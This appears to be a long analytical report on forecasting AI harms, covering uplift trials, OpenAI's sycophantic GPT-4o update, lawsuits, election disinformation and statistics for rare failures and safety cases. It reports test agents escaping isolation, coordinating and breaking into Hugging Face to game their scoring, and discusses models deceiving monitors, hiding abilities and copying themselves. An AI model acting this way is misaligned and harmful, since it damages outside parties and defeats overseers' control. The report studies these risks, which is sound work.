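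An old trial can still provide a baseline, because the success rate of people without AI should change slowly. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed widely about what that rate was. If a later trial with the same tasks finds that 25% of people succeed with AI, researchers will know that this is a large improvement on 5% to 7%. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions are cautious given what Rodriguez and colleagues later found, and a repeat would show whether the forecasters had overcorrected.

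*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using old trials to forecast the uplift from new models, with an equation of this form:

**uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …**

Researchers would choose the values of β that best fit past trials, then put in a new model's benchmark scores. This would save a lot of time, because a developer can run a benchmark in hours. But the method needs many trials that differ only in the model, and existing trials differ in almost every respect.

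The past studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) differ widely. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild effect. Anthropic ran one trial with 30 experts and another with 8 people in a laboratory, and found no significant effect in either. A trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported uplift of 2.53 and 1.70 times, respectively. Plotting these results against benchmark scores would not show whether uplift rose because the models improved or because the tasks and participants changed.

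The organizer of the laboratory trial proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quick tests that developers give every model, to check whether the quick tests are still informative. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than paying for it, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

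Under this plan, a company would sometimes release a model months before a trial showed how much the model helps people. That may be acceptable if the company can tighten the safeguards later, but it would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take those copies back.

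## Harms that tests missed, and predicted harms that did not appear

A miss is a harm that occurs even though pre-release tests gave no sign of it or suggested it would be negligible. A false alarm is a predicted harm that does not occur on the predicted scale or by the predicted date. A forecast is unresolved if nobody has measured the outcome, if the predicted date has not passed, or if people took precautions that changed the conditions it was based on. Forecasts that give a probability are harder to sort, because experts who give a harm a 10% chance may well have been right even if it does not happen.

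A bad output from an AI system may not injure anyone, and an injury that follows one may have another cause. If a chatbot tells a man that he no longer needs his heart medicine, and he then stops taking it and falls ill, the chatbot probably caused his illness. But if he had already stopped taking it before he asked, he might have fallen ill anyway. Many records of real cases show that someone used a chatbot and later came to harm, but not whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

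### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

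The update had passed several kinds of test. OpenAI ran it on sets of questions about subjects such as math, coding and personality. Safety tests mostly concerned malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small group of real users and compared it with the old version by measures such as how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The question sets generally gave good results, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some staff said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it released the update.

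The error was in *m(s)*, the rate of misbehavior in the formula for expected harm. The A/B test used real people's requests, so its usage distribution should have been roughly right. But it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Similarly, a survey might correctly predict that a sugary cereal will sell well without showing whether it is good for the people who eat it.

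The A/B test was also a poor check because a model trained partly to earn approving clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its replies have become worse in other ways. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training, and it believes this reward weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the staff's impressions. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and said it would block future releases because of such impressions, even when the test results were good. That policy would have stopped this update, but how many good updates it would delay depends on how often staff feel uneasy about harmless ones. If they object to ten updates and only one is harmful, OpenAI will delay nine good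 updates to stop one bad one. It may consider that worthwhile, but it can't work out the ratio from a single case.

Pre-release tests clearly missed the problem with the updated model's behavior, but whether the update injured anyone is unresolved. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them in a few days. OpenAI's account describes risks to mental health but does not estimate how many people the update harmed.

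### Emotional reliance and self-harm

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the update was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. OpenAI had misjudged *f(s)*, how often a situation occurs, which helps explain why nobody had measured *m(s)* for sycophancy before the release.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users show signs of serious distress or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. It also compared an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version, on hard test conversations and in real use. The table shows these figures, with the change in test failures calculated from OpenAI's scores.

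| Signs in the conversation | Users in a given week | Test failures, before and after | Change in test failures | Change in undesired replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 73%, 8% | −89% | −65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 23%, 9% | −61% | −65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50%, 3% | −94% | about −80% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users by then. The Decoder calculated that these shares therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it detects them have a large effect.

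OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies only in October 2025, more than two months after the August version of GPT-5 went into use. That version failed the new tests in half of the conversations about emotional reliance and nearly three-quarters of those about mental health. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, but they still show that the August version had a problem.

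For two of the three categories, test failures fell by more than undesired replies in real use, as also happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2. For suicide, the two changes were about the same. The model accounts for only part of the improvement in real use, because OpenAI also began to send sensitive conversations to safer models and gave users easier access to crisis hotlines. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is not always clear which replies are undesired.

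None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. If 0.15% of users show signs of planning suicide in a given week, that is the share of users who are in danger, and talking to ChatGPT may have made some of them safer. To estimate harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use a chatbot. If only 0.10% of those people showed the same signs, ChatGPT might be responsible for a third of the cases among its users, or people in distress might be more likely to turn to it.

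A randomized experiment could separate these explanations, as Zhao and colleagues' experiment did for loneliness. But it would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.10% and 0.15%. We may not be able to estimate the harm term *h(s)* for the rarest and worst outcomes for a long time.

Harm also varies from person to person. Kempermann and colleagues used a judge model to rate the safety of advice with and without information about the user. With that information, the model gave lower ratings for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, it rated the advice safe or very safe, at least as high as without the information. A developer who tests for an average user may therefore slightly overestimate the risk to most people and greatly underestimate it for a few.

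### What the lawsuits allege

Most public claims that chatbots have injured particular people come from lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, and four lawsuits by private individuals followed the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Among other things, the states allege that ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Florida had filed the first such suit by a state in June, alleging that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

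These are allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but it is for a court to decide whether ChatGPT's design led to a particular death, as a mother claims in a case that CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes. The number of suits is also a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because the eight states used the same lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages.

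The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. An age rating is an implied forecast that the product will be safe enough for children of that age, but it doesn't include a predicted level of harm, so people can argue indefinitely about whether it was wrong.

The best-known early case concerned Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the service's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that most of her claims had enough legal basis to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Even a verdict would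 have settled the cause of only one death, and a developer estimating *h(s)* would still not know how common such deaths were.

### Harm during a test

In the cases so far, as is usual, a company tested a model, released it, and only then learned what harm it did. In July 2026, however, the harm happened during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had meant to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

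OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

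The effort was pointless even for the agents. Most already had the answer to their task but believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's version of the program made no such check. It also says that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

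Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they could read more than a thousand transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also examined only about a week of activity. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. It stands by its conclusions, but says that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of the report's wording.

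The attack injured no one physically, but the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers.

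OpenAI expected misbehavior. It was testing whether its models could break into things, and to see what they could do, it had left off some of the safeguards it puts on released models. It relied on isolation to keep the formula's *h(s)* at zero however the models behaved. The isolation failed, and the reduced safeguards made the failure worse.

The formula for expected harm, as developers normally use it, starts on the day of release. A fuller version would be:

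**total expected harm = harm during testing + (chance of release × harm after release)**

OpenAI says that the main cause was a research model that it did not intend to release. The model therefore posed no risk of harm after release, but the harm it did during testing was serious enough to require outside investigators. A company that asks only whether a model is safe to release would not have considered this harm, and refusing to release the model would not have prevented it. More thorough tests of a model's ability to attack computers can reduce harm after release by helping the developer judge the risks, but they also give the model more chances to attack someone during the tests.

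When a product fails in a test market, usually only its maker loses money. Tests of AI systems can harm people who never agreed to them, as happened to Hugging Face and to the targets of Mythos 5 during the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation the same month. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Whether the break-in was foreseeable

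On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it objects to (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

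OpenAI's reply does little to answer the claim. If every lab had already identified the problem, an attack of some kind was easier to foresee. The reply is a better argument about fairness than about foreseeability, and it depends on when the other labs identified the problem, since Anthropic and Meta reported their incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also had specific warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected software, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people in charge of that response did not know about the board or what it meant. It concedes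 in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight. To judge how much the June 27 alert should have worried the staff, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms. We would also need to know how often OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How strongly this supports the state's case depends on when OpenAI learned of the incidents. They would have been a strong warning if it knew of them before July, but not if it discovered them only afterward, when it searched its old records.

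"Foreseeable" can also mean different things to a court and a forecaster. A court may ask whether a careful company would have anticipated this general kind of harm, and the state doesn't need a probability to show that. A forecaster would want to know whether the chance of an attack on an outside company was 1% or 50%, and whether anyone had written the figure down before the test began. A company could reasonably have expected some agents to eventually misuse the internet if they got access to it, but it would have been much harder to predict that 700 of them would organize an attack lasting more than two days on one particular company.

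### Disinformation in the 2024 elections

False alarms receive less attention than missed harms because they leave no disaster to investigate. The clearest candidate is the fear that AI-generated misinformation would affect elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The accompanying report highlighted new AI tools and upcoming elections in several large countries. Five years earlier, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 partly because of similar fears.

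That same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers who counted such material found little of it. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, identified 16 viral examples of AI disinformation or deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images) in the UK general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta, the owner of Facebook, said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around the year's major elections.

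Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine *Wired* had collected. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them, such as campaigns' use of AI to translate speeches. They argued that people could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving a real photograph a false caption.

If they are right, the forecasts were wrong about harm. AI made it easy to produce fakes, and Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. But harm depends on how much AI adds, and there was already more misleading material than most voters had time to look at. Ignoring that existing material is the same mistake as judging how much a model helps people without checking how well they would do on their own.

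Defenders of the forecasts have three replies. The first is that precautions worked. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American presidential election. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and a refusal does not show that the person would have deceived anyone. Other image generators had fewer restrictions in 2024. If safeguards were the main reason for the lack of harm, those tools would likely have produced many damaging fakes, but the counts include few.

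Another reply is that the effects are slow. People who know that any recording might be fake may gradually stop believing real ones, and politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. Neither effect would show up in a count of viral fakes, or by the end of an election year. This is a reasonable concern, but it differs from the forecast of early 2024, when many people feared visible damage to that year's elections.

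The last reply is that researchers' counts may leave out AI disinformation they can't detect. A fake video that goes viral attracts fact-checkers, but thousands of short comments written by AI may look like comments written by people. The Alan Turing Institute found no good evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of the American presidential election, but said it couldn't be sure because there was too little data on how such material affects voters.

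Later reports of influence campaigns have the same weakness. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to try to turn Americans against data centers, and placed it in the lowest impact category of a scale for such campaigns. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that people who misuse its products achieve little, and it might not have detected a more skillful campaign.

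The prediction that fakes would visibly disrupt the 2024 elections in many countries was therefore wrong. The milder prediction that AI would make political persuasion somewhat more dishonest is unresolved, and it was too vague to score. If the experts had predicted, say, at least 500 viral deepfakes in the UK campaign, the count of 16 would have proved them wrong.

### Why incident counts are not rates

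Forecasts of harm are hard to check against a list of incidents, because the list doesn't give the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. California's figure is more than 80 losses of control, but METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face experiments alone. Eighty incidents would be about one in 1,250 runs if there were 100,000 runs in total, and about one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million.

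A product can also look more dangerous because more people use it. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 60%, from about 500 million in April 2025 to about 800 million in October. If the number of people who came to harm had risen by the same percentage, the rate per user would not have changed.

The numerator, the number of incidents, is no more reliable. Researchers can count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its incidents, so a count of published cases would have included about a third of those the company acknowledged to investigators. OpenAI says that after the attack it searched its old records again with better tools. Such a search can raise the count without any change in how the models behave, so companies that search less can appear to have fewer incidents.

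Publicity also affects incident counts. Anthropic and Meta reported their own models' break-ins in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A plot of incidents by announcement date would show a sudden rise that summer, but part of the rise would reflect companies' greater willingness to look for incidents and disclose them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and it has called for companies to log them systematically.

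Lists of incidents seldom establish cause, so they can include cases such as a death that followed a conversation with a chatbot but had other causes. They can also miss many harms. A person who pays too much tax because of a chatbot's advice may never notice, and someone whose chatbot talked them out of seeing a doctor may not connect the resulting harm to the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

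A developer can still learn from a single confirmed incident. It proves that the harm is possible, as a successful stress test does, and it often reveals a situation nobody had thought to test. OpenAI began testing for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and it did not first need to know how many people had made bad decisions because of the model's flattery.

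## Why rare and catastrophic failures are hard to forecast

Some of the most serious failures may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Suppose a developer tests a model on *n* independent conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives, approximately:

**95% upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n**

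A test that finds no failures can still set an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. For example, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a developer needs 299 clean prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1%. AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for that.

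Even if testing rules out a failure rate of 1%, a widely used system could still fail many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. The table uses the upper limit of the failure rate in the same calculation.

| Conversations tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
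|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.58% | 5.8 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so a billion uses take less than a day.

The true number of failures could be zero, so the upper limit is not a forecast. A clean result can be uninformative. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked a small model to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information about them. In 2,000 attempts, both the original model and a version trained to write safer code typically made no mistakes, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Telling the two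 apart took a few hundred thousand attempts.

The formula also assumes that each test is an independent sample of real use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points to published results that do not fit this assumption, including an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task. A thousand attempts at one task show very little about how a model would handle a thousand different situations. A reported failure rate of 0.0% also may not mean zero failures, because one failure in 3,000 attempts rounds to the same figure.

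### What a simulation of a million conversations can miss

Deployment simulation usually estimated the rates of more common failures to within a factor of two or so, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare ones. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. The developer would need to simulate 30 million to raise that chance to 95%, and a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

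The audit may also miss a new kind of failure that appears only a few times. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If there were at most ten new kinds to find, the audit could rule out any that occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000 replies. A kind just below that threshold could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

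Many rare kinds of failure can add up to a common problem. If a model has 1,000 kinds of failure and each occurs once in a million conversations, it fails about once in every 1,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would probably reveal at most two of these kinds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore proposes an upper limit on the combined probability of all the kinds that a test has not yet revealed. The researchers tried it on 4,961 coding sessions whose failures they had already classified, so they could compare the limit with the true probability. A developer cannot make this comparison for an unreleased model because its failures have not been classified.

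### Oversampling and reweighting

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include risky situations more often than they occur in real use, and then correct for the difference. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations ask an agent to delete files, and that the agent destroys something important in 1 in 10,000 of those. If it never fails in other conversations, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million.

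A random sample of 1 million conversations would contain about 1,000 requests to delete files, and probably no failures. If the developer instead tests 500,000 requests to delete files and 500,000 other conversations, it can expect about 50 failures, all among the deletion requests. Multiplying the failure rate for deletion requests, 0.01%, by those requests' real share of conversations, 0.1%, gives the correct overall rate of 1 in 10 million.

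However, the estimate is only as good as the developer's guess about where the risk lies. If the 500,000 other conversations contain no failures, their failure rate could still be 6 in a million, which is 60 times the rate the developer estimated. The developer has measured the suspected danger quite precisely, but knows less about everything else than it would have learned from a random sample of 1 million.

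Software can sometimes find the risky inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave models school math problems with varying names and numbers, and found that the mistakes clustered. On one problem, about 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their algorithm learns which inputs tend to cause mistakes, tests those more often and reweights the results to correct for this. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling, which takes about 10 million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. But the algorithm needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few.

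Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They change the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then count each of its harmful answers as a fraction of a failure. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the real model directly.

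Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training until failures become common and then extrapolate back to the trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. Both methods require access to a model's internals or exact word probabilities, so outsiders can use them only on open models or with the developer's help. They also estimate the rates of only those failures that somebody has already thought to look for.

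*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare behavior, such as an extremely long answer, in steps, using only the model's answers. If one answer in ten passes a certain length, and one in ten of those passes a greater length, then one answer in 100 passes the greater length. Six such steps reach a one-in-a-million event. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior will occur in real use.

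### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper written mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to forecast a failure that has not yet occurred in testing. The method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same query. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a random answer will show the behavior being forecast. If a model refuses a dangerous request 998 times and complies twice, the elicitation probability is about 0.2%, so a test that asked only once would almost certainly record a refusal.

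A large deployment will probably include queries with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. To forecast how high they will go, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* (psi). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

**ψ = −log(−log p)**

**log S(ψ) = a × ψ + b**

*S(ψ)* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. Setting *S(ψ)* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, which is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries. The researchers expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

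Suppose that, on the line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^4, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10^3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10^1.69, or 2%, even though hardly any query in a test of 1,000 would exceed 0.1%.

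Researchers can use the same line to forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment will show the behavior. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one will is 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some errors were so large that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the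 straight-line method.

Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that a model would write one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but much smaller than the chance of a harmful answer in general. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave each query to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answers. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

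### Where the extrapolation fails

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not test what happens when they differ. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Forecasting a billion queries from a test of a million would be within that range, but with a test of a thousand, the deployment would be a million times larger than the test.

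In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and their forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

Forecasting rare failures by extending a line from the highest test scores can go wrong if the line bends beyond the range of the test, or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that occurs in real use. If one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works on the model, a test of 1,000 queries will probably not include it. The ten highest scores will then all come from ordinary queries, and a line extended from them will not account for the trick.

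Angell and colleagues had more success. They used harm estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. But they split the set at random, so both parts contained the same kinds of question, and the part they predicted was only about 2.3 times as large as the part they used.

The forecasts can also err in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum scored other WildChat conversations on measures such as reply length and toxicity, and most of those forecasts were too high on average. For one measure of offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000. A marketer can correct a consistent bias, but raising every forecast here by a fixed factor would worsen those that were already too high.

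Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so they advise checking the model with measurements not used in training.

### Three kinds of rare failure

Some rare failures happen again and again. If a model destroys a user's files once in 10 million conversations, it will do so about 100 times in a billion. Chance would typically change that count by only about 10, so a developer that had forecast 50 could double its next forecast, much as a marketer adjusts a conversion rate, and see over several releases whether the correction holds. Finding the failures is harder, because false alarms can easily outnumber them.

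Other failures become possible only when a model gains a new ability. If a company's assistant can now pay salaries as well as answer questions about them, replaying old conversations can't show how often it will pay the wrong people. Oversampling doesn't help, because the old conversations contain no requests to pay salaries. The developer could write some, but it would not know how much weight to give them. Williams and colleagues accept that their proposed remedy would not be enough here. A limited release could supply the first real requests. If the first few failures are not disastrous, the developer can then count them like any others.

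The last kind is a single catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies the use of language models to estimate risks, notes that some of the probabilities involved have no observable true value to compare an estimate with. Waiting helps very little. If each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that ten releases pass without one is 90%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 99%. Ten safe releases are therefore almost as likely under either estimate, although one risk is ten times the other. By the same arithmetic as for prompts, ruling out a 1% risk per release would take 299 releases without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay the same from one model to the next.

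Marketing corrections can help only with failures that repeat, because they need past outcomes.

### The case for stress tests and safety cases

For new abilities and single catastrophes, developers have to rely more on stress tests, which are meant to find out what can go wrong rather than how often it will. They can combine the results in a safety case, which Schwarzer and Niekum describe as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't copy itself to another computer, that a monitor would detect any attempt, and that staff could then shut the model down in time. Developers can test each claim without waiting for a disaster. If the model can't copy itself even with experts' best help, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would try.

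This argument is persuasive up to a point, because knowing how often a failure occurs is of little use when one occurrence is too many. Williams and colleagues also recommend investing in other methods that focus on such risks. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that a search for failures can mislead, either by turning up a failure so unlikely that no user would ever encounter it or by missing a likely one because the testers tried the wrong kind of attack.

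A more basic objection is that nobody can check a safety case against outcomes either. If no catastrophe follows, the argument may have been sound or the developer may have been lucky. The numbers in a safety case can also give false confidence. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent. A model skilled enough to deceive the monitor might also have hidden its abilities from the testers, and the chance of all three failing could then be close to 1%.

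There is also no agreed standard for how strong the argument must be. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models existed, and that scientific consensus on the newer systems is lacking.

Safety cases can still be useful despite this objection, because a test can show that an argument is wrong even if no test can prove it right. *Scalable Delphi* proposes two such tests for risk estimates. The method behind an estimate should give accurate answers to similar questions whose answers are known, and the estimate should move in the right direction when relevant evidence is added. Agreement with experts is evidence for an estimate but not proof, since experts can be wrong.

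A developer could treat the claims in a safety case the same way. To test the claim about the monitor, it could stage 1,000 attempts by a model to copy itself and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor misses 300, that seriously weakens the safety case. If it catches all 1,000, the 3/*n* formula puts its failure rate below 0.3%, but only for attempts like those the developer thought to stage.

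## What AI would need for a calibration record of its own

When a failure happens often enough to be counted, a developer could try to correct its forecasts the way marketers correct purchase intentions. The argument for doing so has four premises, and the table gives a separate judgment on each for behavior, use and harm. If all four hold, a correction fitted to earlier releases should improve the forecast for the next one.

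| Premise | Model behavior | Human use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts can be paired with outcomes | Yes, for a few OpenAI models | Not yet, but it would be easy | Rarely |
| Outcomes are observed | Mostly | Mostly | In part |
| The bias is stable | Doubtful | Unknown | Unlikely |
| The next system resembles the last | For most upgrades | For most upgrades | Only if users and safeguards stay similar |

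### Forecasts and outcomes

The best evidence for the first premise is the 60 forecast rates that Williams and colleagues compared with real ones. But these come from only three releases, and a single fault in the simulation could push many of a release's forecasts off in the same direction. Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem:

**effective number of pairs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

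Here *n* is the total number of pairs, *m* is the number per release, and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same release. A study with 60 pairs, 20 per release, is equivalent to about 21 independent comparisons if *r* is 0.1, and to fewer than six if *r* is 0.5.

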